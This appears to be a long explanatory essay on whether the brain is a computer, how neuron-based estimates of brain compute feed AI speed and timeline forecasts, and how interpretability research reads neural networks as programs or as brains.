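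But a stored-program computer can change its own program in much the same way. On the teaching computer, a store instruction that writes to address 101 would replace the program's second instruction while the program was running. Weights that change during use therefore don't rule out calling the brain a computer.

McCulloch and Pitts also proved that loops can replace changeable synapses. For example, a synapse might start to work only after its axon and the receiving cell have been active at the same time. A network with fixed connections can do the same with a few extra cells. One detects the coincidence and starts activity circulating in a loop, and another passes on the axon's signal only while the loop is active. This network stores the coincidence as circulating activity instead of as a change in a synapse's weight.

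This supports Brette's claim that the modeller decides what counts as a parameter and what counts as a variable. But a distinction that depends on the description can't settle whether the brain is a computer. The more important difference between computers and brains is how freely each can rewrite itself. A store instruction can put any number at any address, and so turn any instruction into any other. The learning rule in the example can turn AND into OR, but no sequence of inputs will make that cell compute "A and not B". Brains have many learning rules, some of which weaken synapses, so they are much more flexible than this cell. Still, nobody has found a mechanism in the brain that can set any chosen synapse to any chosen value.

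### The replacement test

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees that the distinction between hardware and software doesn't apply to it, but he thinks this matters little. A mechanical adder has no software, but it carries out binary addition because of how it is built. Some watches have gears that work out the date through leap years. Byrnes calls the brain "a machine that runs an algorithm" in this sense, and he avoids the word "computer" because it makes people think of laptops.

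Byrnes proposes a thought experiment to show that the claim has content. He estimates that about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in the central nervous system deal directly with the body and the outside world. Most of these are the roughly 200 million cells of the retinas, and the rest include the neurons that drive muscles. In the thought experiment, these cells are kept, the other 99.8 per cent are removed, and a radio link connects the remaining cells to a computer. Byrnes holds that with a fast enough computer and the right program, the person would be as competent as before and just as likely to survive and reproduce. A computer could not replace 99.8 per cent of a lung, because no program can move oxygen into the blood.

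One reader of Byrnes's argument objected that doctors can already replace a heart with a pump or a kidney with a dialysis machine, while nobody can replace a brain. But a pump has to move blood, whereas Byrnes claims that a replacement for the brain would only have to process information.

Another reader objected that engineers start with an algorithm and then build a machine to carry it out, whereas nobody did this for the brain. Brette similarly objects to the word "machine". In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Brains beyond computers*, he defines a machine as something made for a purpose and says that living organisms aren't engineered. Byrnes answers that nobody designed the eye either, but the principles of lenses explain how it forms an image. He expects the principles in textbooks on algorithms to explain the brain in the same way.

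The most serious objection is that the test is too easy to pass. The same reader who asked Byrnes for a definition of "algorithm" noted that a brain would pass even if a computer needed 100,000 times as much work to imitate it. A steam engine's governor, which uses spinning weights to open and close a valve, would also pass, because a speed sensor, a computer and a motor could do the same job. The test therefore distinguishes organs that control things from organs that move or transform materials, but it shows little about how the control works.

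Brette wants "algorithm" to describe how something works, as a finite set of elementary operations that a system applies in order, and he denies that a governor generally has one. In a blog post, *What is computational neuroscience?*, he compares a row of falling dominoes with a tent that someone pushes. Physics describes both, but only the dominoes go through separate steps. He thinks neurons are more like the tent because they affect one another in continuous time. The integrate-and-fire equation fits this view because it has no steps until a simulator divides time into them.

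Byrnes allows algorithms to include continuous quantities and randomness, so he could accept everything Brette says about the tent and still call the brain's activity an algorithm. Their disagreement goes beyond the word, because Byrnes expects the replacement to work and Brette doubts that algorithms can capture all behaviour. Nobody can run the experiment, so the case for Byrnes's prediction rests on the assumption that ordinary physics governs neurons and that a computer can simulate that physics closely enough.

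### Computing without being programmable

Maley thinks both sides have picked the wrong criterion. Many analog computers compute even though they are neither universal nor programmable with software. He also argues that the theory of computation can't determine which physical objects are computers, just as number theory can't determine how many clouds are in a photograph.

Under Maley's own criterion, something computes if it has a mechanism that responds to and changes only the physical property that does the representing. A digital circuit can hold 86 as a pattern of high and low voltages. Adding to it by changing those voltages is a computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not. Rubbing out the top half of each digit of an 86 on a blackboard, which leaves something like "oo", changes the symbols but is not a computation either. Maley also excludes light switches and lifts,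 because the discrete states they go through represent nothing.

The moth's hearing circuit passes Maley's test because the firing rate represents how close the bat is, and other cells use that rate to determine whether the moth steers away or tumbles erratically. An experiment could disprove this by showing that the cells that control the wings respond only to the exact timing of the spikes. The rate would then not be a representation in Maley's sense. Brette objects that "representation" needs as much explaining as "computation", and Maley has no complete account of it.

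Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that the claim that the brain is a computer has to be either literally true or false. In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, a summary of her 2021 book chapter, she treats the comparison as an analogy that scientists choose for a purpose. It lets them focus on the features of a neuron that process information and ignore those that only keep it alive. Without a simplification of this kind, nobody could model a cell with thousands of synapses and a changing stock of proteins.

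Her account explains why the comparison can be useful and still mislead. Most models of the Purkinje cell, for example, treat its internal chemistry as support. But if Johansson and colleagues are right that the cell stores the length of a delay, it may store it in that chemistry. Her view fits the fly's compass circuit less well. She says the similarities between brains and computing systems depend on the researcher's aims, but a model that simply added the circuit's waves predicted its output, which is easier to explain if the cells really do add.

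### Whether a rock computes

These definitions have to exclude some systems, or "the brain computes" would mean very little. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that a system carries out a computation if one can match its physical states with the computation's states so that each change in one mirrors a change in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the problem with a rock warming in the morning sun, which would count as computing under this definition.

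| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's temperature | T | T + 1 | T + 2 | T + 3 |
| Matching symbol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input also produces 0, 1, 0, 1, so by Putnam's definition the rock is such a gate. In 1988 Putnam used this kind of matching to argue against the view that the mind is a computation. *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, on the Brains Blog, gives the example of a piece of the Berlin Wall that runs Microsoft Word. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that computation depends on the observer, and that interpreting a system as computing is therefore no reason to think it is conscious.

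The usual reply is that the match must also hold in circumstances that did not occur. A NOT gate that receives a 0 produces a 1 at any time of day, but a rock at temperature T cools down if it is evening. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Neal Anderson and Piccinini add the stricter condition that someone who knows the physical state must not be able to learn more about the rest of the computation than someone who knows only the symbol. The rock fails because anyone who knows its temperature is T + 2 can tell that this is the second 0, which the symbol 0 alone does not show.

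A neuron treated as a logic gate also has trouble meeting that condition. If 1 stands for a spike and 0 for silence, a cell at −70 millivolts and a cell at −51 are both at 0. But with a threshold of −50, one more millivolt makes only the second cell fire, so the voltage predicts more than the symbol does. In a chip, every voltage within the range for a 1 leads to the same next step. The integrate-and-fire equation describes a neuron better than a logic gate does because it includes the voltage.

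Another way to exclude the rock is to intervene on the system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a circuit with four inputs. One gate checks whether the first two inputs match, another checks the last two, and a third outputs 1 if the two checks agree. A small neural network produces the same outputs. One of its hidden units computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, and both turn negative results into zero, so the two units are equal only when the first two inputs match.

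To test whether the network works like the circuit, a researcher can give it inputs that don't match, then replace the values of those two units with their values from a run with matching inputs. If the network's output changes exactly as the circuit's would, the two units do the job of the first gate. No comparable test is possible with the rock. Lyu and colleagues did a rougher version of this test in the fly. When they altered one group of arrows, the activity bump moved much as adding the arrows predicts.

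*Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) similarly argues that a thrown rock does not compute its path, because it has no parts organised to represent abstract states and carry out the changes between them.

What a cell computes still depends partly on interpretation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a device that computes AND or OR depending on who uses its output. Suppose a cell fires only when both its inputs fire. If a spike means 1, the cell computes AND. If silence means 1, its output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. No intervention on the cell can decide between the two descriptions, though its effects on later cells might. This ambiguity is much smaller than the rock's, because the cell can be described as an AND gate or an OR gate but not as a complex program such as Microsoft Word.

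### The disagreements that survive

The table applies the four criteria to three cases. The first three criteria are tests for being a computer or for computing, while Byrnes's is a test for running an algorithm.

| Criterion | Pile of transistors | Moth's hearing circuit | Person with instructions and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could in theory compute any computable function (Richards and Lillicrap) | Disputed | No | Yes |
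| Carries out programs that a user supplies (Brette) | No | No | Yes in 2022, no in 2026 |
| Processes representations through the property that represents (Maley) | No | Yes | Yes |
| A computer could take over its job (Byrnes) | It has no job | Yes | Yes |

Richards and Lillicrap are right that much of the argument is verbal. Someone who says that the moth's circuit computes and someone who says that it isn't a computer may agree on every fact about the moth. But Brette's pile of transistors exposes a weakness in Richards and Lillicrap's definition, because "could in theory" has to require the ability to receive instructions, not just the possibility of rewiring. Under that stricter definition, an educated person still counts as a computer, but a cat probably does not.

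Whether most thinking consists of elementary steps is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on what we call a computer. A model made of steps fits column addition fairly well, but it doesn't obviously fit recognising an animal in a photograph.

People also disagree about how much of a neuron's biology a model can ignore. Chirimuuta's warning is compatible with Byrnes's test, because a replacement program could include as much chemistry as necessary. The warning is a problem for anyone who assumes that spikes and synaptic weights are enough.

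A small version of the replacement test might be possible in the fly. Experimenters would silence the hΔB cells, which add the four arrows. They would calculate the sum on a computer instead and use light to impose the result on the cells that normally receive the hΔB cells' output. If the flies could still find their way back to a spot where they had tasted sugar, adding arrows would be most of what the hΔB cells contribute to that task. If they got lost even though the imposed signal was accurate, the hΔB cells would be doing something the model leaves out.

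## Estimating AI speed and computing power from neurons

In Byrnes's thought experiment, a fast enough computer running the right program replaces most of a brain. AI forecasters want to know how much computing such a machine would have to do each second and how much faster than a person it could run. Many base their estimates on counts of neurons and spikes, and some treat the neuron as a slow switch or a slow processor. A neuron has no instructions to fetch, so it matters how much each estimate depends on that comparison.

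### Ten thousand times faster

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compare neurons with transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. A transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second, while they put even unusually fast neurons at a hundred spikes a second. Suppose that the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations. With a billion operations a second, the sum is

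10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

By one estimate, a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, completing a year of thought in about 53 minutes.

In an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how they arrived at the 1,000, which is not the number of steps needed to simulate a neuron in full. They start with a simplified brain in which each neuron is either firing or not, and fixed circuitry works out the next pattern of firing from the present one. This is McCulloch and Pitts's network in silicon, and it would run at the speed of its transistors. They concede that it is probably too crude to do a brain's work, and that it couldn't learn because its rules are fixed in the wiring. So for each spike they allow 1,000 transistor changes in a row, each depending on the one before, with as many transistors as necessary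 working in parallel.

The argument therefore depends on serial depth, the length of the longest chain in which each operation must wait for the one before it. Depth can be far smaller than the total number of operations. A point neuron with 8,000 synapses needs 8,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions to weigh and sum its inputs, or about 16,000 operations. With enough hardware, a chip can do all the multiplications at once and then add the products in pairs, which leaves 4,000 numbers, then 2,000, and so on until one remains after 13 rounds. The longest chain therefore has 14 operations. At 8 clock cycles each, they take 112 cycles, well within the allowance of 1,000.

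Even a very pessimistic view of the neuron's complexity reduces Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of the computer's speed advantage by only about a factor of ten. The seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues used to copy a simulated cortical cell does about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond it predicts. Many of these operations can run in parallel. A unit in the first layer combines about 45,000 numbers, which takes 16 rounds of adding, and a unit in each later layer combines about 4,500, which takes 13. The longest chain through all seven layers is therefore about 100 operations, or 800 cycles. Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000 cycles for every hundredth of a second, but the network has to repeat its calculation every millisecond. At a billion cycles a second, it would run about 1,200 times faster than the cell.

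The figure of a hundred spikes a second is a weaker part of the calculation. Some inhibitory cells in slices of human cortex can fire more than 300 times a second, which would cut the ratio to about 3,000, while the average neuron fires about once a second, which would raise it to a million. But the speed of a chain of neurons is limited by how long each cell takes to respond to the one before, so firing rate is not quite the right quantity. Feldman and Ballard's 5 milliseconds per step gives a ratio of 5,000.

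### What present chips do with a clock cycle

Erdil (2024) objected to this reasoning before the book came out, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. The clock of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, runs at about a billion cycles a second, but no useful piece of work finishes in one cycle. On Nvidia's A100, reading a number from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading one from the next cache takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds however small they are. A single multiplication has to be large enough to last about 100 microseconds to use most of the chip's capacity.

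A language model with 100 layers needs about 200 such multiplications in a row to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds, so the model produces 50 tokens a second. It can serve many users in the same 20 milliseconds, but this does not make any one user's answer faster. Erdil says this speed is not far from human reading speed and concludes that present models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

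His evidence supports his description of the chips better than it supports his conclusion. He adds that a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But that figure measures total capacity, and no person can read or write at that rate. The 50-token limit also came from a design choice. Chips that Groq and Cerebras designed for quick responses have since generated over a thousand tokens a second from large models, because they keep the weights on the chip beside the arithmetic units.

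Erdil argues more convincingly that the machine's advantage varies widely with the task. He estimates that computers multiply 32-bit integers at least ten billion times faster than people, while the language models of 2024 wrote about 20 times faster than a quick typist. More capable models tend to have more layers, and each layer adds to the chain of steps that must run in order. A single ratio between transistors and neurons can't predict where a particular system will fall in that range.

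### A volley among 7,000 neurons

In an online discussion of the passage, one critic of the book estimated that one volley of spikes among 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, amounts to about 700 billion operations. An H100, a later Nvidia chip, would need about a millisecond, or a million clock cycles, to do that many, which is a thousand times the allowance of 1,000 cycles.

The critic's figure of 700 billion operations is wrong for a single volley. It is the number needed to multiply one 7,000 by 7,000 matrix by another, 2 × 7,000³. A volley is a list of 7,000 numbers, one for each neuron, so the calculation multiplies a matrix by a list. That takes 7,000 × 7,000 = 49 million multiply-adds, or 98 million operations. In the critic's millisecond, the chip could process 7,000 different volleys through the same connections. At its full rate, the chip needs about 0.1 microseconds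 of arithmetic for one volley.

Moving the data takes much longer than the arithmetic. The chip has to load 49 million weights from its main memory, which takes about 15 microseconds at one byte each and 3.35 terabytes a second. The arithmetic units would be idle for over 99 per cent of that time. Because of this von Neumann bottleneck, operators of AI systems prefer to run many volleys through each set of weights once the chip has loaded it. Still, the neurons need 10 milliseconds between volleys at a hundred spikes a second, so the chip remains nearly 700 times faster.

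An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that giving every weight its own multiplier could avoid the waiting. A model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. The engineer estimated that such a machine could run about a million times faster than a brain, but thought nobody would build it for that purpose because slower machines that share their hardware earn more from the same amount of silicon.

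Erdil replied that the speed of light limits how fast a large computer can run. A machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers, one for each synapse on a high estimate, would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock that had to reach the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second. But distance slows the brain too. A spike can take 20 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain, about 6,000 times as long as light would need to cross the machine.

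So a machine built for speed, with the right program, could physically run much faster than a brain. The ratio is a poor guide to the speed of the AI systems people run, because their owners balance speed against cost.

### Counting the brain's operations

Computing power usually means the number of floating-point arithmetic operations a machine does per second (FLOP/s). In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do. Carlsmith was at the time a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy with a background in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts. His main method multiplies three numbers.

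| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Average spikes per second at each | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs for each spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Neurons fire much less often on average than the hundred times a second that many earlier estimates used. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimates 0.1 to 2 spikes a second for an average neuron. Carlsmith relies mainly on Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain has available.

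The simplest account counts one FLOP per spike, for adding the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike to cover finer detail, such as how a synapse's effect rises and fades. Sarpeshkar allows 40 for that rise and fade.

Computing when each neuron fires takes additional operations. An integrate-and-fire model takes 5 to 13 FLOPs per neuron per simulated millisecond, so 10¹¹ neurons would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than the table's low estimate for all the synapses. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which simulates the cell's ion channels, would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

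### What dendrites would add

Dendrites could raise the total by a little or a lot. Suppose that an addition takes 1 FLOP and a nonlinear step, such as a threshold, takes 10. A point neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold uses 1,010 FLOPs. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply a threshold, and the cell body then adds the ten results and applies its own, the total is 1,120 FLOPs. The branches make the cell more capable with about a tenth more computation. The increase is limited because a dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs.

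That reduction depends on when the computer does the calculations. Carlsmith's main estimate counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. A cell with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets about one spike per millisecond, which needs 1 FLOP. If the cell also has 100 branches whose thresholds must be recomputed every millisecond, those need 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond. The same dendrites can therefore add 10 per cent to an estimate or multiply it by a thousand.

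The seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues raises the estimate most. Carlsmith calculates that it uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to simulate one neuron, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough.

Energy is one reason to doubt the higher figure. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If neurons did 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second in the ordinary way, each operation could erase only three or four bits, even at perfect efficiency. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use at least 100,000 times the minimum energy. The network is probably large because a neuron's physics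 is hard to imitate with layers of simple units.

A computer may not need to imitate that physics. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. If a Purkinje cell stores the delay before a blink in its chemistry, for example, a model could store the delay as one number and ignore the molecules. Carlsmith also describes a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Its dendrites and cell body appear to carry out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication, which a program could do directly.

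Carlsmith wrote that it would be very strong evidence for higher estimates if a single neuron could learn a useful task thought to need a very large network. The TwinProp experiments of 2026 partly meet this condition, since a simulated cell learned to classify images and to compute 10-bit parity. But 10-bit parity doesn't need a very large network, because eleven artificial units can compute it. The first ten each receive all the inputs, and the *k*th fires when at least *k* of them are active. The eleventh adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. This takes about 110 multiply-adds, far fewer than the 10 million per millisecond needed by a seven-layer network that copies a cell's full behaviour.

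### The estimates disagree, and memory may matter more

Published estimates span a far wider range than Carlsmith's. The US standards agency NIST puts the brain at 10¹⁸ operations a second. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed figures from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a model of populations of neurons, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, for one that tracks individual molecules.

Even a correct estimate of the brain's operations per second would not be enough to identify a computer that could do the same work, because the computer also needs enough memory. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which is Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. But at one byte per synapse, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing the weights would take 1,250 to 12,500 chips. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network,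 he had nowhere to store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's computing power from its communication instead of its arithmetic. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, counts the signals passed along connections each second. The paper multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second to get 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. TEPS probably describes the hard part of simulating a large network better than FLOP/s does, since moving data is what limits computers in these simulations.

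### Cotra's forecast and what happened to it

Open Philanthropy wanted Carlsmith's figure for a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. In 2020 she estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her results as a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

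Running a trained system takes much less computing than training it, so Cotra had to estimate the total computation for training as well as FLOP/s. She made several estimates of this total, which she called anchors. One possible anchor is the roughly 10²⁴ FLOPs that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in 30 years. The highest, about 10⁴¹, represented all the computation in every animal's nervous system over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average, then projected growth in spending and improvements in chips and training methods to estimate when developers could afford that much computation.

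The lifetime anchor, used alone, has already failed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is about 20 times the brain's lifetime total, but GPT-4 could not do everything an educated adult can.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) reviews the rest. Cotra's estimates of how fast companies would raise spending and how fast chips would get cheaper were close. She underestimated algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computing. She had expected about 30 per cent a year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said this was the input she had researched least. The actual rate was about 200 per cent. Together with longer training runs, this made the effective computing available for training grow 10.7-fold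 a year instead of 3.6-fold.

Over six years, effective computing grows by a factor of about 2,200 if it increases 3.6-fold each year, and by about 1.5 million if it increases 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its estimated date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to about 2030.

At these growth rates, the forecast date depends little on the estimate of a neuron's computing power. If the training requirement rises in proportion to the brain's FLOP/s, a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's FLOP/s delays the forecast date by 1.8 years at the growth rate Cotra expected and by one year at the actual rate. Raising the estimate from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to the seven-layer figure of 2 × 10²¹ adds about 11 years at the expected rate and 6 at the actual rate.

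David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, found a deeper weakness, which Alexander reported in the blog's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the AI methods of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain almost no information about how good AI methods were in 2020.

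Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast on his blog Cold Takes, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would build AI by the brute-force trial and error it assumes.

The date is still untested. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Alexander, most current forecasts of human-level AI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and later forecasts come from people who expect present methods to fail.

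### If a neuron is not a processor

Carlsmith compares his question to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would carry the same traffic, but there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to. In the same way, the brain has no instruction rate. If each spike counted as one instruction, 10¹¹ neurons firing once a second would perform 10¹¹ instructions a second. If each neuron counted as its seven-layer copy, the figure would be 20 billion times higher. Nothing in the cell makes one figure more correct than the other, because a neuron doesn't execute instructions of either kind.

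Carlsmith's estimate requires only that a computer can reproduce the effects neurons have on one another, however neurons produce those effects. He says he does not assume the brain does anything like FLOPs. The speed argument also holds if a neuron is only a slow state machine, as long as a chip can compute the cell's next state in a short enough chain of operations. Both arguments would fail if the chemistry inside neurons affected their signals in ways that no manageable calculation could capture.

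Matching parts one to one gives a misleading comparison of chips and brains. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a brain has about 86 billion neurons, but a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers takes about 20,000 transistors. An H100 made entirely of such circuits would have 4 million of them, enough to handle the synapses of about 500 neurons at once. The chip compensates by reusing its circuits a billion times a second, provided that memory can supply the weights.

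## Reading artificial networks as programs or as brains

Comparing chips with brains can be useful even though their parts don't match. Engineers know what every circuit on a chip does, so researchers can use a chip to check whether a method finds the right answer. In 2017 two researchers used one to test the standard methods of neuroscience. Some people who study artificial neural networks treat a trained network as a program to decode, and others treat it as a brain to record from and damage.

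### A video-game chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. A nearly identical version ran the Atari video game console. An earlier project had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how 3,510 of its transistors connect. Jonas and Kording used this wiring diagram to simulate the chip while it started three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as an animal's behaviours and a transistor switching on as a neuron spiking.

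Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three video games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games and 186 for only one. A neuroscientist who found such a result in an animal might conclude that some of the 186 were specialised for Donkey Kong.

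The small teaching computer shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose one program loads, adds and stores numbers, while another only loads and stores them. Damage to the adder stops only the first program, so the adder looks specialised for it. Testing a third program that adds would reveal the error, because the damage would stop that program too. Jonas and Kording point out that the transistors they studied do simple jobs, such as adding, and that the results would probably not carry over to other games.

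Their other analyses also produced results that resembled findings about brains.

| Method | Apparent finding | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | One physical type, in different circuits |
| Compare each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to certain brightnesses | The five examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
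| Average the activity over patches of the chip | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers | The first claim is true and the second is false |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

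None of this produced the description an engineering student could give, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and uses registers and an arithmetic unit to carry it out. Jonas and Kording think better experiments and theories would have helped. The effects of disabling transistors would have been easier to interpret if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation. With a theory that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

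### Whether the chip is a fair substitute

Jonas and Kording concede that a chip differs from a brain in speed, noise and design. They argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of part, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, calls the chip a misleading substitute for a brain. Engineers build computers in layers, so a game's programmer doesn't need to know which transistors will run it, and the same game can run on a different chip. There is therefore little reason for one transistor's activity to track anything on the screen. In a brain, development and learning gradually adjust the neurons themselves according to how well the whole animal does. The essay suggests this is why some cells respond to things that matter to the animal. Its examples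 include human neurons that respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and experiments that erase particular memories in animals.

This is a plausible reason to expect recordings to reveal more about a brain than about a chip, but it doesn't justify every method. The chip had rhythms that served no function, and nobody has yet shown that travelling waves in the cortex compute anything. The essay also accepts that finding such cells, or steering an animal by stimulating them, falls well short of explaining how a brain produces its behaviour. The hierarchy that Jonas and Kording hoped to recover may not exist in a brain. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules made of smaller modules, as a chip does.

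### Weights as a program

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how trained networks work. The neuroscientist's essay describes it as neuroscience applied to language models, but Chris Olah, one of its founders, took his guiding comparison from computing. His *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares the task to working out what a compiled program does. A compiled program is a list of machine codes, like 1104 and 3105 on the teaching computer, without the names and comments that its programmer used.

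| Ordinary computer | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled program | Parameters, which are mostly weights |
| Processor | Architecture, meaning the layout of layers and connections |
| Contents of memory while the program runs | Activations, meaning the activity of the units |
| Variable | Neuron or feature |

A feature is a property that the network represents, such as the presence of a car in a picture. Olah admits that the term is hard to define exactly.

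The comparison suggests a way to understand a network without testing every possible input. A 32-bit adder can receive 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers, about 18 billion billion, which is too many to try. But it consists of 32 copies of much the same small circuit, and anyone who understands that circuit can predict every answer. Olah hopes that a network's weights can likewise serve as a finite description of what it does. A weight means little, though, until a researcher knows what the activations at its two ends represent, just as 3105 means little to someone who doesn't know what address 105 holds. Olah concludes that finding the variables is arguably the central task.

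This mapping fits artificial networks better than it fits brains. The weights of a typical language model stay fixed while it runs, so its parameters and variables are separate. Brette denies that this is true of brains. Researchers can also read every weight and activation in an artificial network, change any of them, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with an animal.

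The mapping is weaker for the order of events. The teaching computer carries out one instruction at a time and can skip some at a branch, whereas a network has no program counter. Its layers act in a fixed order, and a standard network uses all its weights on every input. Changing the instruction 3105 to 3104 makes the teaching computer add a different number, but changing one weight among billions usually has no effect that anyone could describe so simply.

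Variables are also harder to find, because many units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because networks represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. For example, two units whose activity can be positive or negative could represent three features.

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
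| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 has the same activity for B and C, so its activity alone doesn't show which is present. A later unit can detect B if its weights match B's pattern. Its output is −0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, when B occurs alone, and about −0.5 when A or C occurs alone. If A and B occur together, unit 1's activity is 0.5 and unit 2's is 0.87, and the detectors for A and B each output about 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works best when features seldom occur together. Programmers could store three variables in two memory cells in the same way, but they rarely do.

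### How a language model adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested the comparison on one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To deal with superposition, they trained a replacement network to imitate the model's units, using 30 million features that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which features contributed to a given output to form a hypothesis about how the model works, then tested it by changing those features' activity in the original model.

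When Lindsey and colleagues prompted a language model to add 36 and 59, they found two paths working at the same time. One path estimates the size of the answer, with features that represent something like "36 plus about 60 is near 92". The other handles only the final digits, with features that represent "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Someone who thinks of the language model as a program might instead expect it to add column by column and carry the 1, as the ACT-R model does.

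Together, the two results give the answer. The numbers ending in 5 nearest to 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer, so the answer is 95. The rough path can be off by up to about 5 without causing a mistake, and neither path has to carry a 1.

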